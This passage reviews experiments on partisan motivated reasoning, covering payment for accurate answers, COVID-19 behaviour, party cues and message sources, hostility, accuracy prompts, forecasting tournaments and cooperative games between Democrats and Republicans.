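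Paying people for "don't know" answers makes a large difference because many partisans are unsure rather than lying. They have only a vague impression of the right answer, and their party is as good a guide as any. But the experiment in which people could call messages false without penalty shows that some people won't take a safe option when they have one.

Graham has also reanalysed the raw data from 44 American studies that tried to discourage expressive responding, by payment or other means. On average, these treatments reduced the gap between the parties' answers from 19% of the answer scale to 14%. Payment did better than most other methods, reducing the gap by about a third. Even without treatment, Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about which answers were more likely: the two parties' average answers had a correlation of 0.81 across questions. Partisan bias is thus a fairly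 small part of what people believe about most of these subjects, and only a small part of that bias is expressive responding.

Researchers know roughly how much payment changes people's answers, but not why. Both explanations of how payment works predict that it should affect strong partisans and educated people most, because strong partisans enjoy cheering more and educated people know better which answer suits their side. Graham found little sign of either pattern. There is also no convincing evidence that larger payments work better than small ones.

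Announcing the payment only after people have read the evidence can help separate the explanations. By then they have interpreted it, so the money should mainly affect whether they report their interpretation honestly. Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood did this in 2018 with numerical puzzles like Kahan's. *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19* (Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina, 2022) describes Khanna and Sood's results as mixed, since payment reduced the bias among some partisans but not others. It seems that at least some people had read an unwelcome table correctly and then given the wrong answer. However, the participants included few conservatives and nobody with poor numeracy.

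### Ten dollars to listen to an opponent

Researchers can also use payment to test whether people refuse good advice out of dislike. The people in the shape experiment who preferred like-minded advisers might have disliked agreeing with an opponent, or they might have sincerely thought that opponents were worse at the task. Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, reasoned that a large enough prize should overcome dislike but would not correct a sincere mistake.

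Researchers recruited 1,605 Democrats and 1,601 Republicans just after the 2020 election and showed them ten headlines on subjects such as diets. Each participant rated how likely a headline was to be true, from 1 to 7, and then saw the rating of someone who had voted for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. This advice always matched the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, so copying it was always the best strategy. Participants then gave a final rating, which could earn some of them up to 1 cent and others up to $10. With the larger prize, being one point off cost $2 and two points off cost $8.

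Democrats moved less towards the advice when it came from a Trump voter, while Republicans listened to both kinds of adviser about equally. Raising the prize a thousandfold made people a little more willing to take advice in general, so they had noticed the money, but Democrats still discounted advice from Trump voters about as much as before.

They seem to have thought that Republicans gave worse advice. Zhang and Rand asked participants whether Democrats or Republicans had done better at the task in an earlier study, and how sure they were. Participants from both parties favoured their own side, Democrats much more strongly, and a $10 prize for an accurate answer did not change this either. In fact, the two parties were almost equally good at judging these headlines.

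Participants then learned how 20 pairs of Democrats and Republicans had compared. Some heard that Democrats had done better in 17 of the pairs, and others that Republicans had. This two-sentence feedback changed participants' beliefs, which $10 had not done. People who received good news about the other party became about 19 percentage points more inclined to think it was better at the task. Those who received good news about their own party moved only about 12 points in its favour, perhaps because they already thought well of it.

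This is good evidence that Democrats were not knowingly giving up money to avoid siding with a Republican. It is weaker evidence that no motive was involved, because a motive can lead a person to sincerely believe something flattering about her party, as Zhang and Rand acknowledge. They also did not test whether people took more of their opponents' advice after the feedback. The estimated effect of the prize was close to zero but imprecise, so $10 might have closed a fair part of the gap without the experiment detecting it.

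Even so, the experiment suggests a limit to what higher stakes can do. If Helen thinks Joe knows nothing about restaurants, offering her a better dinner will make her more determined to ignore him. She would be more likely to listen if she found out that he has been right about the last five restaurants.

### When the mistake is your own

Ten dollars is still much less than people sometimes lose through false beliefs. COVID-19 was a harsher test, since someone who was wrong about the virus could die of it. People also decide for themselves whether to be vaccinated, whereas a single vote rarely decides an election. Some psychologists argue that people process information more carefully when their survival depends on it. If so, partisans should have agreed more about the pandemic than they usually do about other subjects.

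Peterson and Iyengar found no sign of this in July 2020. *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* describes their survey of 1,447 Democrats and Republicans, who chose a news report to read before answering each of five questions about the virus. The parties' rates of correct answers differed by an average of 29 percentage points, compared with 32 points on subjects such as immigration and climate change. Offering 25 cents for each right answer raised accuracy about the virus by 1 point, and offering $1 raised it by 3. As in their earlier study, money hardly changed which sources people chose, and Republicans were 34 points more likely than Democrats to pick a right-leaning one. These results agree with Robbett and Matthews's finding, described earlier, that people gave much the same answers about the pandemic whether or not their own answer decided their bonus.

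When vaccines arrived, people acted on these beliefs. By autumn 2021, about 90% of Democrats but only about 60% of Republicans told pollsters they had received at least one dose. Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz compared deaths among registered voters in Florida and Ohio with the number expected from earlier years. Before all adults could get a vaccine, excess death rates were similar in the two parties. Afterwards, the rate was 43% higher among Republicans. The researchers did not know which individuals had been vaccinated, so other differences in behaviour may have contributed, but the gap was larger in counties with lower vaccination rates.

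Expressive responding can't explain this, since people wouldn't risk death just to express a view to a pollster. But this doesn't show that stakes have no effect. Andrew Levin and others estimated that a Covid-19 infection in 2020 carried about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death for a 25-year-old and about 1 in 70 for a 65-year-old. Older Republicans were more likely to get vaccinated than younger ones, as we would expect if danger made people more careful, though they also got access sooner and stronger urging from their doctors.

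A severe penalty for error can make someone careful only if he knows about it. A person who believes that the virus is harmless and the vaccine dangerous thinks he is protecting himself by refusing it, and the more he values his life, the more firmly he will refuse. He may not discover his mistake, because most unvaccinated people survived and had no reason to think they had been wrong. Joe stands to lose only the pollster's $2, but he at least knows he will lose it if he is wrong.

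Studies of household spending, however, disagree about whether partisans act on what they say about the economy. After a presidential election, the winner's supporters say the economy will soon improve, and the loser's supporters say it will soon get worse. If they believe this, the winner's supporters should spend more freely and the loser's supporters should save. Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber reported in 2009 that spending rose after elections in places where the winning party had more supporters. Mary McGrath later added more elections and years to their data and found no such effect. Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Nasim Khoshkhou compared partisan shifts in optimism after the 2008 and 2016 elections with household spending records and also found no effect on spending. Other studies do find one, including some that Rholes and Wabitsch cite.

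Partisans who don't change their spending may not have meant what they told the pollster, or they may have meant it but not thought it applied to them. Using daily Gallup surveys, Zilinsky and Bisbee (2025) found that answers about society as a whole were the most open to political influence, while answers about people's own finances were less affected. Someone could sincerely think that the president is ruining the country and still buy a new truck, because he knows what he earns and that his employer is hiring. He gets regular evidence about his own finances from his bank statement, but nearly everything he knows about the national economy comes from other people.

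## Does a change of framing, source or goal restore open updating?

In the survey by Prior and colleagues, mentioning President Bush cancelled the effect of payment, so removing such reminders might help people even when nobody pays them. Researchers have also tried changing who delivers a message, how threatened people feel and what they are trying to achieve. These experiments measure different outcomes, so their successes can't simply be added together. For example, Joe could come to like Democrats more, or stop sharing false news, without changing his mind about handguns.

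### Hiding the parties

In 2013, NASA published a graph of Arctic sea ice that many people misread. It showed a steady decline over about 30 years, but the line turned upwards at the last point, as PBS's *How seeing a political logo can impair your understanding of facts* explains. People who focused on that point expected the ice to grow. Conservatives made this mistake more often than liberals.

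In *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, Guilbeault, Becker and Centola (2018) asked 2,400 Americans to use the graph to forecast the amount of ice in 2025. Participants earned up to $2.50, depending on how close they came to NASA's projection, and could revise their forecast twice. Some worked alone. The others belonged to online networks of 20 liberals and 20 conservatives, where each person saw only the average forecast of four other members and exchanged no arguments with them.

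At first, about 61% of conservatives and 74% of liberals correctly forecast a decline. In networks that didn't show anyone's politics, these figures rose to 88% and 86%, Sloane reports in *Can Social Media Networks Reduce Political Polarization on Climate Change?* People who revised alone improved by less than 5 percentage points. In other networks, the researchers put the Democratic donkey and the Republican elephant at the bottom of the screen, and Centola told Sloane that "all the social learning effects disappeared".

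The detailed results are less dramatic. The table shows how much people's average forecast error fell between their first and last attempts, in millions of square kilometres of ice.

| | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|
| Revised alone | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Mixed network, no political cues | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Mixed network, members' politics shown | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Mixed network, party logos shown | 0.56 | 0.47 |

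By this measure, conservatives improved as much with the logos as without them, and liberals improved more when they could see political cues. The logos seem to have mattered more on the researchers' main measure, which was whether people forecast a rise or a fall. But Guilbeault and colleagues ran the three kinds of network at different times over about a year, so they did not randomly assign people to see either logos or a plain screen. They compared each kind of network with people who revised alone during the same period.

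A smaller test, with 677 people, did randomly assign political labels. Participants saw forecasts from four computer programs posing as other participants. Conservatives clearly improved when the forecasts had no labels. When labels showed which forecasts came from liberals, any improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Liberals improved either way. This fits the claim that political cues interfere with learning, but a clear improvement in one group and an unclear one in another do not prove that the groups differed.

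The networks probably helped because most members were right to begin with, so their neighbours' forecasts tended to pull people towards the truth. On a question that most people get wrong, the same process could pull them away from it. In five networks of only conservatives, 71% ended with the correct trend, compared with 88% of conservatives in mixed networks without cues. But *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, from the GW School of Media and Public Affairs, describes a later study in which single-party groups also became more accurate and less polarised. Becker warned that the participants in that study wanted to be accurate, and that people who want to stir up controversy might behave differently.

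Guilbeault and colleagues used only one question and could not show any lasting effect on people's beliefs about the climate. Hiding the parties would also be hard outside an experiment, since news about a policy usually includes who supports it. Ferrari (2024), in *Does informing partisans about partisan bias reduce partisan bias?*, instead warned participants that party cues can lead them to support policies they would reject if they thought about the content. The warning weakened the influence of party cues in some cases but not in others.

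Party cues don't always make people ignore the other side, either. *Updating amidst Disagreement* reports that partisans who knew their own party's view still took the other party's position into account, as long as they could answer on a scale instead of choosing for or against. Both studies measured support for policies, which people can change without learning any new facts.

### Thinking about your own health

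Joe might treat a political question more like choosing a restaurant if he first thought about how the issue affected him. James and Van Ryzin (2017), in *Motivated Reasoning about Public Performance*, came close to testing this. They asked 661 Americans about the Affordable Care Act, the health law that President Obama signed in 2010. Half first answered questions about their political views and the proper role of government, while the other half first answered questions about their own health and whether they worried about paying for care.

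Some participants then looked at a chart and chose up to three statistics they considered most useful for judging the law. Each statistic showed how many states had improved on some measure, such as the number of uninsured children, and how many had got worse. James and Van Ryzin scored each person's choices by subtracting the number of states that had got worse from the number that had improved. After the political questions, Democrats' choices favoured the law by nearly 30 states more than Republicans' did. After the health questions, Democrats and Republicans chose similar statistics.

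Other participants rated the strength of four pieces of evidence. Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about the favourable evidence if they had answered the political questions, but the questions made no clear difference to their ratings of the unfavourable evidence. Whichever questions they had answered, Democrats rated the law's effects on health care over 30 points higher than Republicans did on a 100-point scale, and the parties moved slightly closer after seeing the evidence. So thinking about their own needs changed how people handled some of the evidence, but not their beliefs about whether the law had improved health care.

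The statistics covered 2007 to 2012, before the main parts of the law took effect, so it was reasonable to call them weak evidence. Everyone answered either the health questions or the political questions, so we can't tell whether the health questions reduced bias or the political ones created it.

Baekgaard, James and colleagues (2019), in *Citizens' Motivated Reasoning About Public Performance*, therefore added a group that answered neither set. They gave 1,051 Americans a table like the one about skin cream, comparing the results of two health insurance plans. Some saw the plans labeled "Plan A" and "Plan B", while others saw them labeled as a plan under the Affordable Care Act and one from an employer. The employer's plan always had better results, the answer Democrats would like least. Naming the plans reduced Democrats' rate of correct answers by about 12 percentage points.

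Democrats did about as badly with no preliminary questions as after political ones. This was in March 2017, when Republicans in Congress were trying to repeal the law, so politics may already have been on their minds. The health questions only partly reduced Democrats' bias. Republicans answered correctly almost 15 percentage points more often after the health questions, but the names of the plans hardly affected their answers. For Republicans, at least, the health questions seem to have encouraged more care with the numbers in general rather than reduced party loyalty.

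The same researchers asked 3,228 Danes to compare a public hospital with a private one that had better results. People who favoured public services gave fewer correct answers when the table named the type of hospital. The drop was almost 6 points if they had answered no questions first, and 10 to 12 points if they had first answered political or health questions. Chance could explain the difference between these figures, but they do not suggest that a practical frame helped.

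A practical frame may do more when people have a real decision to make. Lerman, Sadin and Trachtman (2017) found that Republicans were less likely than Democrats to buy insurance through the health law's exchanges. In a large field experiment, they found that playing down the government's role and emphasising the private market could close this gap. Someone choosing insurance is in much the same position as Owen choosing dinner, because they bear the consequences of a bad choice themselves. But a Republican can buy a good plan through an exchange and still believe that the law is a failure.

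### Who is speaking

Joe might take Marta's study more seriously if a hunting organisation had published it. This could be bias towards his own side, but it could also be good reasoning, because a finding is more credible when its publisher would have preferred a different one.

Suppose Joe thinks there is a 20% chance that a new gun law would save lives. He expects a gun control group to endorse the law almost regardless, with a probability of 90% if it would work and 80% if it wouldn't. He thinks a hunting organisation would rarely endorse it, with a probability of 20% if it would work and 4% if it wouldn't. The likelihood ratios are

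$$\frac{0.90}{0.80} \approx 1.1 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.20}{0.04} = 5$$

The gun control group's endorsement raises Joe's confidence only from 20% to 22%, while the hunters' endorsement raises it to 56%. The political scientist Adam Berinsky found a similar pattern with the rumour that Obama's health reform would create "death panels" to decide who received care. Quoting a Republican who rejected the rumour did more to correct it than quoting a Democrat.

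Carpenter and Cruz (2026), in *Oneness With the Source as a Means of Reducing Motivated Reasoning*, tested a different explanation, that people resist a message from the other side because it feels like an attack on who they are. In two studies, Americans read the same argument for taxing meat to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, from an organisation that described itself as conservative, liberal or politically neutral. In the first study, 651 people reported how willing they were to promote the tax, about two weeks before reading the argument and again just after. The second study measured attitudes instead.

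Participants' sense of "oneness" with the organisation helped explain why a source that shared their politics was more persuasive. However, they reported this feeling only after reading the message, so some may have felt closer to the organisation because it had persuaded them. If people resist persuasion to protect their identity, a source's politics should also matter most to people whose politics are central to their identity. Carpenter and Cruz did not consistently find this.

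These studies' outcomes also can't show whether people reasoned better. A conservative who supports a tax because a conservative organisation proposed it may be following his side as much as when he opposed it.

Describing a source as an opponent can also reduce its influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on a question such as whether rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT tried to persuade each of them of the economists' view in a short conversation. Beforehand, some read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the other party's sources. The strongest version also included a picture of Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, with a politician from that party.

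Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning. That warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28%, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. The conversations still changed many minds, but earlier successes with conspiracy theories may have been partly due to people not yet seeing AI systems as political opponents.

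People who received the strongest warning wrote and argued more. This could be a sign of motivated reasoning, but it could also be a reasonable response to learning that an adviser is biased. The warning had about the same effect whether or not the mistaken belief was one that the person's own party tends to hold. Distrust of the source explains this better than a desire to defend party beliefs, which should have made the warning matter more when those beliefs were challenged. The distrust may have been misplaced, since Democrats and Republicans received opposite warnings about the same system.

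### Feeling under attack

Hostility can make people reason worse even when it carries no information about the subject. Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, ran two experiments in which 6,020 people read information for or against the Affordable Care Act. All of it concerned the cost of health care, which earlier research had found equally important to both parties. When nobody provoked them, Democrats and Republicans changed their opinions in the same direction, often ending up closer together. Over several later surveys, they forgot information that suited their views as quickly as information that didn't.

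In one of the experiments, Kim provoked hostility towards the other party in randomly chosen participants before they read anything, and added insults to some of the messages. These participants became less receptive to uncongenial information and more receptive to congenial information, and the two parties disagreed more after reading the same thing. Someone could reasonably trust an insulting author less, but prior anger at the other party is no reason to change one's view of health care costs. Because Kim chose the participants at random, the groups should also have had similar prior beliefs, which makes this some of the best evidence that a directional goal affects how partisans update.

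Kim's simulations suggest that people who had not been provoked changed their opinions by almost exactly as much as unbiased Bayesians would have. This comparison depends on assumptions about how strong the evidence was, so it is less certain than the difference between the calm and hostile groups. The experiment also started with people in a fairly neutral setting and made them angry, so it doesn't show that researchers could calm people who are already angry, or that those people would stay calm once they turned on the news.

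The best-known attempt to make people feel less threatened is self-affirmation. Participants spend a few minutes writing about something they value, such as friendship or family. Feeling good about themselves in one respect should make them less defensive about their opinions. In 2000, Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Claude Steele reported that people who did this became more open to evidence against their views on capital punishment. Researchers later reported similar benefits during the 2008 presidential election.

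These results have not held up well. In 2021, Benjamin Lyons and 11 colleagues brought together studies by several research teams that had used different versions of the exercise. The teams consistently found little effect on factual beliefs, opinions about policy or feelings about the other party. Writing about friendship might still help some people in some situations, but nobody has reliably shown when.

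*New research challenges a major theory about political bias* (Petrova, 2026) describes surveys of Danish voters by Filip Kiil of the Copenhagen Business School. Kiil tested the idea that if people reject unwelcome facts to avoid discomfort, those who can tolerate discomfort should be less biased. In his first survey, participants were about 31 percentage points more likely to believe a claim about immigration if it suited their politics. People who said they usually accepted unpleasant feelings were just as biased as everyone else.

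In a second study, half the participants listened to a recording that taught them to notice unpleasant sensations without struggling against them. The rest heard one that let their minds wander. Everyone then judged true statements from the national statistics office that contradicted their position on immigration. The exercise made people more accepting of their feelings but no more likely to believe the statements. A third study, which compared politicians with neutral experts as sources, again found no benefit from accepting unpleasant feelings.

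The three surveys included more than 4,100 people, but they covered one subject in one country, and a short recording may be too weak to change a long habit. Still, the surveys and the finding that people don't favour news just because it is pleasant are both evidence against the idea that partisans reject facts mainly to feel better. In Kim's experiment, hostility might have worked by making people want to beat the other side rather than making them uncomfortable.

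### Reminding people to be accurate

People sometimes share false news without considering whether it is true. An accuracy prompt makes them think about this, for example by asking them to judge whether one headline is accurate before they decide which others to share. Researchers measure the prompt's effect on sharing discernment, the percentage of true headlines people share minus the percentage of false ones. If someone shares 40% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, her discernment is 10 points. If a prompt reduces her sharing of false headlines to 27% and leaves her sharing of true ones unchanged, her discernment rises to 13 points.

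Martel and colleagues (2024), who disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work on Republicans, combined 21 studies with 27,828 participants in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*. They analysed the data in 70 ways, and the prompts improved Republicans' or conservatives' discernment in every analysis. In half of the analyses, the size of the effect clearly depended on people's politics. Prompts that asked people to evaluate a single headline worked better for Democrats, but even this difference did not appear consistently when the researchers changed how they measured politics or which participants they included.

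This is strong evidence that the prompts work on both sides, but it covers only what people say they would share. Someone who stops sharing a false story may have doubted it already, so the change doesn't show that she updated any belief. In an earlier field experiment, Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and others sent a prompt to more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing websites. These users then shared news from somewhat better sources, but the researchers measured this mainly over the next day.

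Asking people to be accurate may also weaken the influence of party loyalty on their opinions about policy. Bolsen, Druckman and Cook (2014), in *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion*, found that the influence of a party's endorsement depended on whether people were trying to form an accurate opinion and whether both parties supported the policy.

Forecasting tournaments combine an accuracy goal with regular feedback. Participants give probabilities for events that will soon happen or fail to happen, and many tournaments score each forecast with a version of the Brier score:

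$$\text{score} = (\text{forecast} - \text{outcome})^2$$

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose Joe privately thinks there is a 60% chance that murders in his state will fall next year, but would like to say 95%. By his own estimate, saying 95% would give him an average score of about 0.36, compared with 0.24 for saying 60%. Exaggerating for his side would damage his record, and everyone could see the damage.

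In a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and others randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions and found that short training in probability and working in teams both made forecasts more accurate. Most of the questions were about world events on which American parties had no fixed position, so these gains don't show that tournaments reduce partisan bias. In 2019, Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes reported that forecasters' political attitudes had also become more moderate, as had the attitudes they attributed to the other side. But moderate views aren't necessarily more accurate, and people who volunteer for months of forecasting are probably unusually interested in being right.

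A tournament also can't settle every political argument. Next year Joe and Marta will learn how many people were murdered in their state, but they won't learn how many would have been murdered under a different gun law. They could both forecast the number perfectly and still disagree about what caused it.

### Working with opponents

Cooperative tasks are the most promising way to make opposing partisans like each other more. Joshua Greene and his colleagues developed Tango, an online quiz in which a Democrat and a Republican play as a team. Democrats are more likely to know the answers to some questions and Republicans to others, so each player needs the partner's help. The game improved people's feelings towards the other party, and some of the improvement lasted up to four months.

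Other friendly contact has had effects that faded sooner. In experiments published in 2022, Erik Santoro and David Broockman arranged video conversations between Democrats and Republicans. Talking about their perfect day greatly reduced participants' dislike of the other party, but the effect had mostly disappeared three months later. Talking about why they disliked the other party reduced that dislike much less.

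It is less clear that warmer feelings lead to better reasoning. In 2023, Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood changed people's feelings towards the other party with an economic game, in which a player from that party was either generous or mean to them. This had little effect on other political attitudes, such as support for democratic norms. Libby Jenke used the same design in 2024 to study belief in misinformation and found that the game had no clear direct effect on it. In a statistical model, reducing hostility appeared to reduce belief in misinformation, but only under assumptions that may not hold.

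These findings are compatible with Kim's. Making someone angry just before she reads an argument may disrupt her reasoning then, but making her like her opponents a little more may not change beliefs she has held for years. Besides warming feelings, Tango may help because its players learn immediately when a partner from the other party was right. But its main results concern how people feel about the other party, so they don't show that a Republican who enjoyed the quiz would give more weight to his partner's evidence about gun laws.
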